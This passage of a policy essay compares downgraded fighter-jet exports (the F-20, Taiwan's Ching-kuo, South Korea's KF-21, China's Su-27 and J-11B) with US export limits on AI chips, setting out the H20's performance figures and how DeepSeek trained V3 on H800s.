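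Part of this resistance was prudent. If the US Air Force flies an aircraft in large numbers, a foreign owner can expect spare parts and improvements for decades. The F-20 never entered production, and its makers could only promise such support, though Bessette notes that the Air Force's supply system would have supported it in any case. Foreign competitors often offered easier credit, and some would sell better missiles than Washington allowed its customers to have.

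Northrop also overestimated the market. In 1981 it expected countries to buy 3,000 fighters in the F-5G's class through the 1990s. By 1986 the Pentagon's arms sales agency expected a market of about 200 fighters over the next five years. The F-20 might therefore have failed even if Washington had refused to sell anyone an F-16. But a small market doesn't explain why Peru and Singapore, which wanted to buy fighters, held out for the standard F-16.

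Buyers refused the F-X fighters because they thought Washington might give in and sell them better ones, and it usually did. A rival such as China has much less reason to expect that turning down an older AI model would get it an American laboratory's newest one, so it may be less ready to refuse a weaker model than those buyers were to refuse a weaker fighter.

### Taiwan cut its programme when better fighters arrived

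Taiwan had much less hope of an exception. In 1978 the Carter administration turned down its requests for the F-4, a front-line American fighter, and then the F-5G. According to Blose, Taiwan still planned to buy about 150 F-5Gs, but the Reagan administration also refused. On 11 January 1982 the State Department announced that "no military need for such aircraft exists" (quoted in Fisher 2018, *Reassessing the Decision to Withhold Sale of the F-20 Fighter to Taiwan*). That August Washington also told Beijing that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually.

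Taiwan therefore couldn't buy even the downgraded export variant, and it set out to develop its own fighter, the Ching-kuo. Washington let American companies help. General Dynamics worked on the airframe, and Garrett developed the engine jointly with Taiwan. The radar was derived from the one General Electric had built for the F-20, the aircraft Taiwan had been refused. The Ching-kuo first flew in May 1989, and Taiwan planned to build about 250.

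On 2 September 1992 President George H. W. Bush, who was campaigning for re-election, announced at the General Dynamics factory in Texas that he would let Taiwan buy 150 F-16s. China was by then receiving Su-27 fighters from Russia. Within months France also agreed to sell Taiwan 60 Mirage 2000-5s. Taiwan then cut its planned Ching-kuo fleet roughly in half, to 130.

Taiwan's F-16s were partly an older product. They were A and B models, while the US Air Force had been receiving the C and D models since the mid-1980s. However, their electronics were much newer than those in the original A and B models. This makes Taiwan the best example so far of an older product leading a capable buyer to scale back its own programme.

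The sale wasn't the only possible reason for the cut. The Ching-kuo had weak engines for a modern fighter and a short range. It was also expensive to build in small numbers, and Taiwan had little chance of exporting it to governments that wanted good relations with Beijing.

But Taiwan knew about the engines before 1992 and still planned to build about 250 aircraft. The Ching-kuo's weaknesses probably mattered more once there was something better to buy. Buying 210 foreign fighters must also have left less money for domestic ones, so the budget pressure was partly an effect of the sales. It is harder to say how much each of the F-16 and Mirage deals contributed to the cut, because they came so close together.

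The imports shrank the Ching-kuo programme but didn't end it. Taiwan finished the 130 aircraft around the end of 1999, by which time the F-16s had arrived. It might have continued because of existing contracts, or because it feared being cut off by its main supplier, which had already refused to sell it fighters. Taiwan has yet to field a successor fighter of its own design, but its engineers kept enough of their skills to develop a jet trainer from the Ching-kuo.

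Israel's experience was different, because it already had the standard F-16 when it began developing its own fighter, the Lavi. Bessette, writing before the programme was cancelled, described American financial and technical support as vital to it and noted that the Lavi might compete with American exports. In August 1987 the Israeli cabinet cancelled the programme by a single vote. Costs had risen, and the United States was pressing Israel to buy more F-16s instead. Having the F-16 did not stop Israel from starting the Lavi, but it made the programme easier to give up when costs rose.

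### South Korea bought the F-35 and kept building

South Korea's president announced the goal of a home-built fighter in 2001. In 2014 the country ordered 40 F-35As, the American stealth fighter, and expected the purchase to bring technology for its own project. In 2015 Washington refused to transfer four of the technologies it wanted most:

- a radar that steers its beam electronically;
- an infrared sensor for finding other aircraft;
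- an optical system for aiming at targets;
- a jammer against enemy radars.

The Soviet Union had likewise kept its better radar and its infrared sensor out of the MiG-23MS. In both cases the supplier was more willing to export the aircraft than the sensors used to find the enemy.

South Korean companies and government researchers developed the four systems themselves, with some foreign help, including Israeli help testing the radar. The fighter, the KF-21, first flew in July 2022. South Korea ordered 40 of them in 2024 and 2025 and planned to have 120 by 2032. The engine is still an American design, built in South Korea under licence, so the US government keeps some control over production and exports.

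South Korea would probably have built some version of the KF-21 even if Washington had agreed to everything, perhaps sooner and with more American parts. The project was already 14 years old when the United States refused in 2015, and the refusal mostly determined who would develop the aircraft's radar and sensors. It embarrassed the South Korean government, which had led the public to expect the technology, and gave supporters of a domestic radar a very good argument.

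Washington refused to sell Taiwan an advanced fighter but let American companies help it build one. Taiwan scaled back that programme once it could buy a better aircraft. South Korea got a better aircraft but not all the know-how, and it continued its own programme. In these two cases, what each government wanted from its programme mattered more than the transfer of technology.

Taiwan mainly needed modern fighters to face China, and the F-16 could do the Ching-kuo's job better. South Korea needed aircraft too, but it also wanted an aerospace industry that could design, modify and export them, which it couldn't get by buying the F-35. Its air force still had a use for the KF-21 even with the F-35, because the KF-21 was meant to replace old F-4s and F-5s and could serve alongside a smaller number of stealth fighters.

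Another reason to build a fighter was to control what it carried. Dawn's November 2025 news report *US F-35 jets to be sold to Saudi Arabia* describes Israel as the only country allowed to fit its own weapons and jamming equipment to its F-35s. South Korea could not do this with its F-35s, but it could design the KF-21 around weapons it chose.

South Korea in 2015 was also much richer than Taiwan had been in 1992, and it had better prospects of selling its fighter abroad. Two programmes are too few to separate all these causes. But a government that wants AI mainly as a tool seems closer to Taiwan's position, and one that wants its own AI industry seems closer to South Korea's.

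Both countries also relied on the United States for help in a war. Taiwan could let its fighter programme shrink partly because it expected American support, however uncertain, against the enemy it was arming against. China couldn't count on such support, so an older AI model would probably slow a rival less than Taiwan's cut suggests.

### Rank and performance

A buyer can object to a weaker product because it performs worse, or because accepting it means a lower status among the supplier's customers. The F-20 comes close to separating these reasons, because Northrop greatly improved its performance while the official label stayed the same. Thomas Jones, the company's chief executive, complained in 1984 that no sovereign nation could be expected to welcome an aircraft that Washington insisted on calling the "F-X Intermediate". He was trying to sell the aircraft, so he had an interest in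 blaming the label. But Bessette came to much the same conclusion, that customers wanted something "good enough for the Air Force" and couldn't be persuaded otherwise.

The older F-5 had lower performance but no such label, and it sold very well. Many of its early buyers had few alternatives except second-hand American jets, so the label wasn't the only difference. Still, the published limits on the F-X gave every air force chief official confirmation that his new fighter was second-rate.

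The downgrade is much less visible in the F-35. According to Dawn, the United States flies the most capable versions and every other country receives a lesser one, with software being one way to make them differ. The aircraft has the same name and much the same shape everywhere, so a country can join what TRT World's *Will Trump’s sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia reshape Middle East's military* calls an "exclusive club" of operators without announcing that it has bought a lesser version.

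Saudi Arabia's planned F-35 purchase has made this harder to keep quiet. Since the years after the 1973 war, the United States has committed to preserving what it calls Israel's qualitative military edge. Sherman explains in *How a Saudi F-35 deal could impinge on Israel's strategic edge* that this policy was meant to let Arab partners buy American weapons while ensuring that Israel could still defend itself. The commitment is now American law, so Washington has to rank its Middle Eastern customers against one another.

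In November 2025 President Trump, with the Saudi crown prince beside him, said that Israel would like the Saudis to get planes of "reduced calibre" and that he didn't think this made the prince too happy. He thought both countries should get top-of-the-line aircraft. Within about a day, American officials told reporters that the Saudi jets would be less advanced than Israel's. One defence analyst thought the Saudis were unlikely to receive the AIM-260, a new air-to-air missile with a range of more than 120 miles. Without that missile, Saudi pilots would be at a serious disadvantage even in identical aircraft, much as Iraq's tank crews were with weaker ammunition.

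On 17 September 2026 the United States approved a possible sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia for $24.3 billion. It said the deal would not alter the regional military balance, but American intelligence warned that China might gain access to sensitive technology (Ynet, *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Congress still had to review the sale, and Morganbesser expected opposition there (*Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, 2026). *Israel concerned Saudi F-35 sale could undermine IDF’s military edge* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that Israel's defence establishment also opposes the sale.

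Israel's objection is about military strength as well as status. It would keep the better aircraft, but its air force's lead over a neighbour's would narrow. The evidence that rank matters to Saudi Arabia is mostly Trump's guess about how the crown prince felt. Saudi Arabia has gone ahead with the purchase anyway, which suggests that a buyer will accept a lower rank if the product is good enough and no equal is on offer. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar have also been offered the F-35, but as of November 2025 their deals were stalled, partly over what the aircraft would be able to do.

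Trump was much blunter about the F-47, the next American fighter. When he announced it in March 2025, he said that the United States might sell versions to allies but would like to tone them down by about 10 percent, because someday they might not be allies. He didn't say which capabilities would be reduced, though most air forces would hardly miss a little range and might care a great deal about a slightly weaker defence against radar. Allies may find his reason harder to accept than the reduction itself, since it gives them cause to wonder what else Washington might do to the aircraft if relations soured.

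Nobody has yet had to decide whether to buy an F-47. In September 2026, the general in charge of the programme said it would fly by 2028 (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Industrial Base Concerns Over Building F/A-XX And F-47 Remain*).

Europe may be an early test of whether weaker American fighters stop buyers from building their own. Lenta.ru's *В США оценили провал европейского истребителя FCAS* (2026), a Russian news report, says Germany and France have decided to stop developing a joint new fighter, part of a programme called FCAS. It also relays suggestions from the American defence site TWZ that Washington might offer Europe the F-47, perhaps only in simplified form, and that the partners might yet revive their project in some form. The programme failed because the partners fell out, before there was any F-47 to buy, so its collapse isn't evidence about the effect of American exports. An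 offer of a toned-down F-47 would give European governments a reason not to try again, although Trump's explanation for toning it down would be a reason to build their own fighter.

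## What did China do with the fighters Russia sold it?

Of the countries that bought downgraded weapons, China comes closest to being a rival of its supplier. It fought a brief border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969, and it already had an aircraft industry when it began buying Russian fighters in the early 1990s. But it wanted them mainly for a possible war over Taiwan, in which it might face the United States, so a fighter could be well worth buying even if it was older than Russia's best.

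### The MiG-21 and the J-7

*Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011) explains that the Soviet Union largely created China's aircraft industry in the 1950s. In 1961, when the alliance was already failing, Moscow licensed China to build the MiG-21, a new supersonic fighter. China received three complete aircraft and 20 kits, but cooperation ended in 1962 before all the technical documents had arrived, so Chinese engineers had to work out the rest from the samples.

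China's version of the MiG-21, the J-7, first flew in 1966, but China didn't approve it for serial production until 1979, 18 years after receiving the licence. By then Western air forces were receiving fighters a generation newer. The Cultural Revolution caused some of the delay by removing many of the managers who ran Chinese industry. In the 1980s China sold an export version with British electronics to Pakistan, Iran and several other countries.

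### A seven-year-old fighter

The United States and Western Europe banned arms sales to China after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Moscow was still willing to sell, and in 1991 China agreed to buy the Su-27, a large twin-engined fighter that the Soviet air force had flown since 1985.

The first aircraft arrived in 1992. Saunders and Wiseman count 12 in that batch, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counts 24, and the trade publication FlightGlobal counts 26. A second batch of 24 had arrived by 1996. Saunders and Wiseman put the total at 48, which fits the FAS count for the first batch better than their own.

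China got the Su-27SK, the export version, which had the same airframe and engines as the standard Soviet single-seater and slightly downgraded electronics. Moscow had downgraded the MiG-23MS much more. The Su-27SK was mainly a lagged variant, because its age set it back more than the downgrade did. It was seven years behind when delivered, and Saunders and Wiseman call it dated technology by the mid-1990s.

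In 1996 Russia licensed the Shenyang Aircraft Corporation to build up to 200 Su-27s under the name J-11. Published values for the deal range from $2.2 billion to $2.7 billion. China promised not to export the aircraft, and it had to keep buying the engines, radar and other electronics from Russia. Mikhail Simonov, the head of the Sukhoi design bureau, had negotiated the licence without Moscow's approval. President Yeltsin's government found it hard to reject it because a partnership with China was central to its Asia policy.

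### From Russian kits to the J-11B

Shenyang's first two J-11s flew in December 1998, but they were so poorly made that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. The factory assembled only five aircraft in its first three years. By 2002, its quality was high, and it was making enough of its own parts that the Russian supplier could leave some out of the kits.

By late 2004 China had received 105 kits and Shenyang had delivered 95 finished J-11s. The programme then stopped at about half the planned number. Saunders and Wiseman say Russia cancelled the rest after discovering that China was developing its own version. A Russian newspaper report from November 2004, reposted in the online forum thread *What is this*, says China had asked Sukhoi in May to stop sending kits. Airforce Technology also says the programme stopped because the basic J-11 no longer met the Chinese air force's requirements,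 and that Sukhoi offered China an upgraded model.

Saunders and Wiseman find China's explanation odd, because its air force was still flying large numbers of much older J-8s. But a government could reasonably keep flying old aircraft while refusing to build another hundred copies of a 1985 design. China had probably learned what it wanted from the kits by then, and its engineers had begun replacing Russian systems in 2002 or 2003.

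The result, the J-11B, entered service in 2008 with a Chinese radar and Chinese air-to-air missiles. Chinese industry sources claimed that roughly 90 percent of its parts and subsystems were Chinese designs. That figure may be too high, because Russian authorities have arrested several Chinese citizens since 2008 for trying to smuggle out Su-27 parts. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) reports that when Russia protested about the copying, China replied that the J-11B was a new aircraft, with better electronics and weapons and more composite materials.

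China fielded its own equivalent of the Su-27 in 2008, 17 years after first buying the fighter and 12 years after getting the licence. The Chinese version still needed Russian engines. The Soviet air force had first flown the Su-27 in 1985, and by 2008 the US Air Force already had the F-22, a stealth fighter a generation ahead.

Alongside licensed production, China developed a smaller fighter, the J-10, with Israeli help and a Russian engine. Saunders and Wiseman date its entry into service to 2006. China also bought a prototype of the Su-33, a naval relative of the Su-27, from Ukraine and used it to develop the J-15. Russia had lost control of that technology when the Soviet Union broke up, much as Moscow had lost control of the MiG-23s that Egypt passed to China.

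Meanwhile, China kept buying finished aircraft. In 2000 and 2001 it received about 80 Su-30MKKs, an upgraded two-seat relative of the Su-27. CSIS's *How Deep Are China-Russia Military Ties?* puts China's orders for Su-27s and Su-30s between 1990 and 2005 at about 270 aircraft, for $10–11 billion. Taiwan halved its own fighter programme once it could buy better aircraft, but China used imports to equip its air force while its designers caught up.

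### Why Russia sold anyway

Russia needed the money because the Soviet collapse had left its arms factories short of orders, and China was one of the few large customers available. Saunders and Wiseman cite a US Defense Department estimate that Russia delivered $7–10 billion worth of arms to China between 1990 and 2002. Russia's position was so weak in the early 1990s that it accepted poor-quality barter goods as part of the payment.

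Russia also hoped to stay ahead of China. In The Moscow Times' *In Arms Trade, China Is Taking Advantage of Russian Desperation*, the arms expert Vadim Kozyulin said Russian engineers had concluded that the best defence against copying was "permanent advancement", so that by the time China had copied one fighter, Sukhoi would have a better one to sell.

Selling downgraded weapons preserves a supplier's lead only if the supplier advances as fast as the buyer learns. Russia didn't advance that fast, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, while Russia's Su-57 entered service in 2020. The sales helped keep Sukhoi in business but didn't preserve Russia's lead.

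Russia became more cautious after the J-11B. The Diplomat's *How China’s Jets Threaten Russia* (2010) describes Russia as reluctant to sell its latest systems because it feared China would copy them and then compete for export customers. The Asan Forum reports that Russian arms sales to China averaged well over $2 billion a year at their peak in the early 2000s. They fell rapidly after 2006 and later averaged about $800 million a year, mostly for engines and other components. Sales fell partly because Russia refused to sell some weapons and partly because China no longer needed others.

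### The Su-35

In November 2010 Russia nevertheless said it was willing to sell China the Su-35, a much-improved descendant of the Su-27. The two countries took until 2015 to agree on a sale of 24 aircraft for about $2 billion, the Su-35's first foreign sale, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 2016/08* (2016), a Finnish economic bulletin.

After its experience with the J-11, Russia sold China complete aircraft with no licence to build more. CSIS's *The Changing Nature and Implications of Russian Military Transfers to China* says China also signed new intellectual property agreements and promised to buy Russian weapons in larger volumes. A minimum order partly protects the seller from a customer that wants only a few samples to take apart.

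Konstantin Makienko, a Russian defence analyst, thought China mainly wanted access to the Su-35's engine and powerful radar. If he was right, China valued the fighter largely for parts it still struggled to make itself.

China hasn't ordered more Su-35s or put a copy into production. It had less reason to because its factories were already making the J-16, a two-seat fighter derived from the Su-30, and developing the J-20. *Russia Fears Losing Ground to the PRC in World Arms Market* (AIN, 2018) reported concern in Moscow that Chinese arms exports were growing at Russia's expense. At the end of 2025, foreign customers had 90 combat aircraft on order from China and at least 68 from Russia (George, Djokic and colleagues, *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, 2026). These counts include armed trainers, so they aren't directly comparable, but Russia's fear of a new competitor was reasonable.

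### What copying didn't supply

The engine held China back longest. The turbine blades in a fighter engine work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. An engineer who takes an engine apart can measure a blade but can't easily tell how the factory made the alloy and cast the blade to survive for hundreds of hours.

China had already tried to copy an engine, with little success. In 1975 it bought 50 British Spey engines and a licence to make them. The Spey was about two decades old but still a generation ahead of what Chinese factories could build. Cheung and colleagues report that China agreed to assemble only ten because it believed studying a few samples closely would be enough. Rolls-Royce sent advisers, but the factory wouldn't let them in, so Chinese engineers visited them at their hotels to ask questions. The advisers pointed out that a manufacturer learns to make engines by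 making a lot of them. China didn't certify its own version, the WS-9, until 2003.

China was also short of money and experts to develop jet engines. Over 20 years, it spent about 5 percent as much on one of its main early engines as a comparable Western programme would have cost. In 2010 the Chinese Academy of Engineering had only five aero-engine experts, most of them retired.

China developed the WS-10 to replace the AL-31F, the Russian engine in the Su-27. In 2009 the head of China's state aircraft company admitted that the WS-10 was "unsatisfactory in its quality". Saunders and Wiseman wrote in 2011 that it came close to the Russian engine's performance but took twice as long to reach the same thrust, which could kill a pilot who had to restart it in flight. Engines made up about a third of China's arms imports between 2011 and 2015, according to BOFIT.

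The WS-10 engine did improve. Chinese media reported that factories made 266 of them for the J-11 programme between 2010 and 2012, and later versions went into the J-10C, the J-16 and the J-20. A more powerful engine for the J-20, the WS-15, is now in early production.

| Foreign product | When China got it | Chinese equivalent | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiG-21 fighter | Licence in 1961 | J-7, approved for serial production in 1979 | 18 |
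| Spey engine | Licence in 1975 | WS-9, certified in 2003 | 28 |
| Su-27 fighter | Purchase in 1991 | J-11B, in service in 2008 | 17 |
| AL-31F engine | First Su-27s in 1992 | WS-10, in quantity from about 2010 | 18 |

The 1996 licence left Russia in control of both the radar and the engine. China replaced the radar by 2008 but took longer to replace the engine, which Russia was still willing to sell. Buying Russian engines may have made a domestic one less urgent, since China could field new fighters without it. But engines are harder to make than most other parts of a fighter, so the delay is only weak evidence that buying them slowed China's work on its own.

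### Do complex weapons resist copying?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) argues that this kind of difficulty is general and growing, because modern weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. The paper disputes many scholars' assumption that a country that starts behind can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research.

An imitator needs an advanced industrial and scientific base to make use of foreign designs, according to an article in The Washington Post. Its writers say the imitator also needs know-how that engineers acquire by solving problems and often can't put into words. Their *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, in War on the Rocks, quotes a former US defence secretary and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

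They test the argument by comparing two attempts at imitation. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a revolutionary battleship, in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. But China was still struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite a large espionage campaign and far better communications than Germany had.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China might trail the United States in stealth technology but was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis discussed this point in the second part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The objection is strong because a country can overtake the supplier it learned from without catching up to the leader, as China has arguably done with Russia.

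A rival may not need to match the leader. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony written for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, described most Chinese weapons as worse than the best Western ones but much cheaper and good enough for many buyers. Weaker aircraft could also be good enough in a war close to China's coast, where China could use more aircraft than its opponent.

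Chinese aircraft since then have weakened the Gillis' case without refuting it. Saunders and Wiseman had expected the J-20 around 2020, about 15 years after the F-22. It entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and China has since built it in large numbers. But 12 years is still four times as long as Germany needed to answer the Dreadnought, and outsiders can't tell from public information how close the J-20 comes to the F-22 in stealth or electronics.

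China copied a complex fighter to make the J-11B, but it had complete aircraft, kits and manufacturing documents to work from, and Russian technicians corrected its early mistakes. Shenyang also assembled about a hundred aircraft before China fielded its own version. The licence gave China the practical experience that the Gillis say a spy can't steal, so the J-11B doesn't contradict their argument. China had turned down most of that experience with the Spey, and it took 11 years longer to produce its own version of that engine.

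This suggests the terms of a sale can matter more than the product's age. Chinese manufacturers learned more from a 1985 fighter they were licensed to build than they would have from a newer one without a licence.

### Would China have taken longer without the purchases?

China now imports few weapons. It was the world's largest arms importer between 2003 and 2007, with 12 percent of the total, according to figures that Cheung and colleagues cite from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute that tracks the arms trade. SIPRI's latest figures, compiled by George and colleagues, put China's share at 5.2 percent in 2016–20 and 1.3 percent in 2021–25. Its imports fell by 72 percent between those two periods, and it dropped to 21st place, the first time it had been outside the top ten since 1991–95.

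They attribute the fall in China's arms imports to its growing production of its own weapons. Russia's war in Ukraine may also have contributed by leaving Russia with less to export and disrupting Ukraine's sales. Russia still supplied 66 percent of those imports. Earlier SIPRI figures, reported in the South China Morning Post's *China cuts arms imports to rely more on its own weapons tech*, suggest that what China still needed from abroad included helicopters, as well as engines and gas turbines from Ukraine.

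China would probably have taken longer to reach this point without Russian fighters. In the 1980s, when China could buy some Western electronics but no modern fighters, its industry barely narrowed the gap with Soviet and Western air forces. Cheung and colleagues think access to former Soviet technology may have advanced parts of China's defence industry by a generation or more, with fighters among the areas that gained most. As late as 2016, The Diplomat's *Without Foreign Military Tech, Where Would China's Military Be?* judged that the overwhelming majority of Chinese military technology depended on foreign systems.

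The number of years the purchases saved is much harder to estimate. A 1985 CIA assessment, also cited by Cheung and colleagues, estimated that stolen Western technology shortened Soviet weapons research by up to two years for projects at an advanced stage and up to five years for projects at an earlier stage. China could have saved more time, because it started further behind and had Russian help. But the CIA was estimating the effect of theft on a different country, so its figures are only a rough guide.

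The J-7's 18 years are close to the Su-27's 17, even though China had far more foreign help the second time. The Su-27 was a much more complex aircraft, which would have lengthened the work, but China was also richer and politically calmer in the 1990s than in the 1960s, which would have shortened it. Nobody can measure these effects well enough to isolate the effect of Russian help.

The J-10 gives a slightly firmer estimate of the time China saved. China developed the airframe mostly without Russia, but the aircraft that entered service in 2006 used a Russian engine, the AL-31F, and China's own WS-10 wasn't available in quantity until about 2010. Without Russian engines, the J-10 might have arrived four years later. The delay could have been longer if China's engineers learned from the AL-31F while developing the WS-10, or shorter if China, unable to import an engine, had funded the WS-10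 more heavily sooner. For China's fighter industry as a whole, a saving of five to fifteen years seems plausible, but that range is closer to a guess.

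## How was Nvidia's H20 cut down, and what could it still do?

Outsiders can calculate how much Nvidia cut down its chips for China, whereas they can only estimate how much Russia held back from the fighters it sold there. The calculation is possible because the US government, which treats China as a rival, published numerical limits and Nvidia designed each export chip to fit within them. The best known of these chips, the H20, could do only about 15 percent as much arithmetic as the H100, the chip it was based on, but it could sometimes generate text faster.

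### Arithmetic, memory and links

A chip's arithmetic speed is how many calculations it can do each second. Its memory bandwidth is how fast it can fetch data from its own memory, and its links determine how fast it can exchange data with other chips.

During training, a chip processes thousands of words at once and can use each weight it fetches from memory on all of them, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Training a frontier model also takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links between them leave chips idle.

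A trained model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation from memory, but it does very little arithmetic on them. Memory bandwidth then becomes the main bottleneck, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a hardware paper from DeepSeek.

A model with 30 billion 16-bit weights fills 60 gigabytes. An H100 takes about 18 milliseconds to read all the weights, but only about 0.06 milliseconds to multiply and add once for each. For a single user, a chip with half the arithmetic speed would therefore generate text just as quickly. Arithmetic speed matters more when the chip is reading a long question, because it can process all the words together, and when it is answering many users at once.

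### October 2022: slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export control agency, set the first general American limits on AI chips for China. Its rule covered chips that could both exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions, and score at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

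Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, just over the arithmetic limit. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 was far over both limits.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by reducing either. It slowed the links between chips and left the arithmetic that AI models use at full speed. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

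### How DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800

DeepSeek used the H800 to train V3, the model it later built R1 on. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text with 2,048 H800s. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running.

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek divided much of the model into smaller networks called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. This saves a lot of arithmetic but puts more traffic on the links between chips, because tokens have to be sent to experts on different chips.

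DeepSeek's engineers reduced the delays caused by this traffic in several ways. They scheduled the work so that a chip could calculate on one batch of text while exchanging data for another, which kept most of the communication from adding to the total time. They also saved enough memory to avoid splitting the arithmetic within each layer of the model across several chips, a common technique that requires a lot of communication. And they did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as 16-bit ones.

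To use these methods, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, so those units could not do the model's arithmetic at the same time.

By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. The company put the cost of training at $5.576 million, but that assumes chips rent for $2 an hour and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Slower links between chips didn't stop a capable Chinese company from training a model close to the frontier. It is harder to tell how much they slowed the company down, since nobody has published a training run of the same model on H100s. DeepSeek's methods also don't show that the restriction made its engineers more inventive, because using fewer weights per token and lower-precision numbers saves money on any chip.

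DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, more than a year after Washington extended its licence requirement to the H800. Like Egypt with its MiG-23s, Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought.

### October 2023: less arithmetic

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that some chips outside its original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new rule dropped the condition on the speed of links between chips. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that condition, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Slower links no longer kept a chip outside the limits, so Nvidia had to reduce how fast its chips could do arithmetic.

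The new rule measured arithmetic by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per operation)

The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations. Specification sheets already count this way, so the score is their figure for trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip scores differently with numbers of different lengths, the highest score counts.

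Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that speed relies on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. The rule uses the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H800 had the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP was now more than three times the highest limit.

The H20's specifications come from the trade press. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The 8-bit figure, 296 trillion, gives the same result. The H20 was 1.3 percent below one of the rule's limits, 2,400.

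The rule also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this limit, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each below the TPP limit, to match a restricted one. Together, the two measures restricted a data-centre chip if it had any of these:

- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6;
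- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

Exporters of the weaker chips in these groups could notify the bureau and wait 25 days for any objection instead of applying for a licence.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts the H20's performance density at 2.9 and the H100's at 19.4. The H20 was well over the 1.6 density limit, which it escaped only because its TPP was below 2,400. It also had to stay below a density of 3.2, and narrowly did. Patel, Nishball and Xie described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line" in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023).

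Dividing TPP by density gives an area of about 815 square millimetres for both the H20 and the H100, so the H20 was as large as the H100 but did much less arithmetic. Nvidia couldn't have made it much smaller, because a chip with the H20's TPP and an area below 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit of 3.2. Wccftech reports that the H20 had 41 percent fewer cores than the H100. Its arithmetic speed was 85 percent lower, so Nvidia must also have slowed the remaining cores.

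### What the limit missed

The TPP formula includes neither memory nor the links between chips, and Nvidia gave the H20 plenty of both. Its memory was larger and faster than the H100's. The hardware site Guru3D listed its link speed as 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's. The table adds the H200, a later chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and better memory, using Nvidia's published specifications.

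| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| TPP | about 15,800 | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

If memory bandwidth is the only limit, the H20 can read the whole 30-billion-weight model in 15 milliseconds and generate about 67 tokens a second for one user, compared with about 56 for the H100 and about 80 for the H200. The H20 is therefore 19 percent faster than the H100, close to the advantage of "over 20%" that Patel and colleagues reported in November 2023.

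The H20 loses this lead when it serves many people at once. It can read the weights once for everybody, but each extra user adds 0.4 milliseconds of arithmetic per token, compared with 0.06 milliseconds on an H100. With about 44 users the two chips are equally fast, and with more the H100 is faster. This rough calculation leaves out the stored conversations, which also have to be read from memory, so long conversations would help the H20.

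The H20's weakness in training is much harder to work around. A developer would need about 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and would have needed roughly 13,700 H20s to do it in the same time, even if they had worked together perfectly. Wccftech reported a price of around $12,000 per H20, so the chips alone would have cost about $164 million. A large Chinese technology company could afford that, but it would also have to power and connect them.

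The bureau had mainly worried about training, and by that standard its limit on arithmetic worked fairly well. But running models has since become a larger part of AI development. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1 write out long chains of working before they answer, so they depend more on how fast a chip can generate text. The H20 therefore became more useful after Washington had set the limit. The US government restricted the chip in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof".

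### A cut-down chip or an older one?

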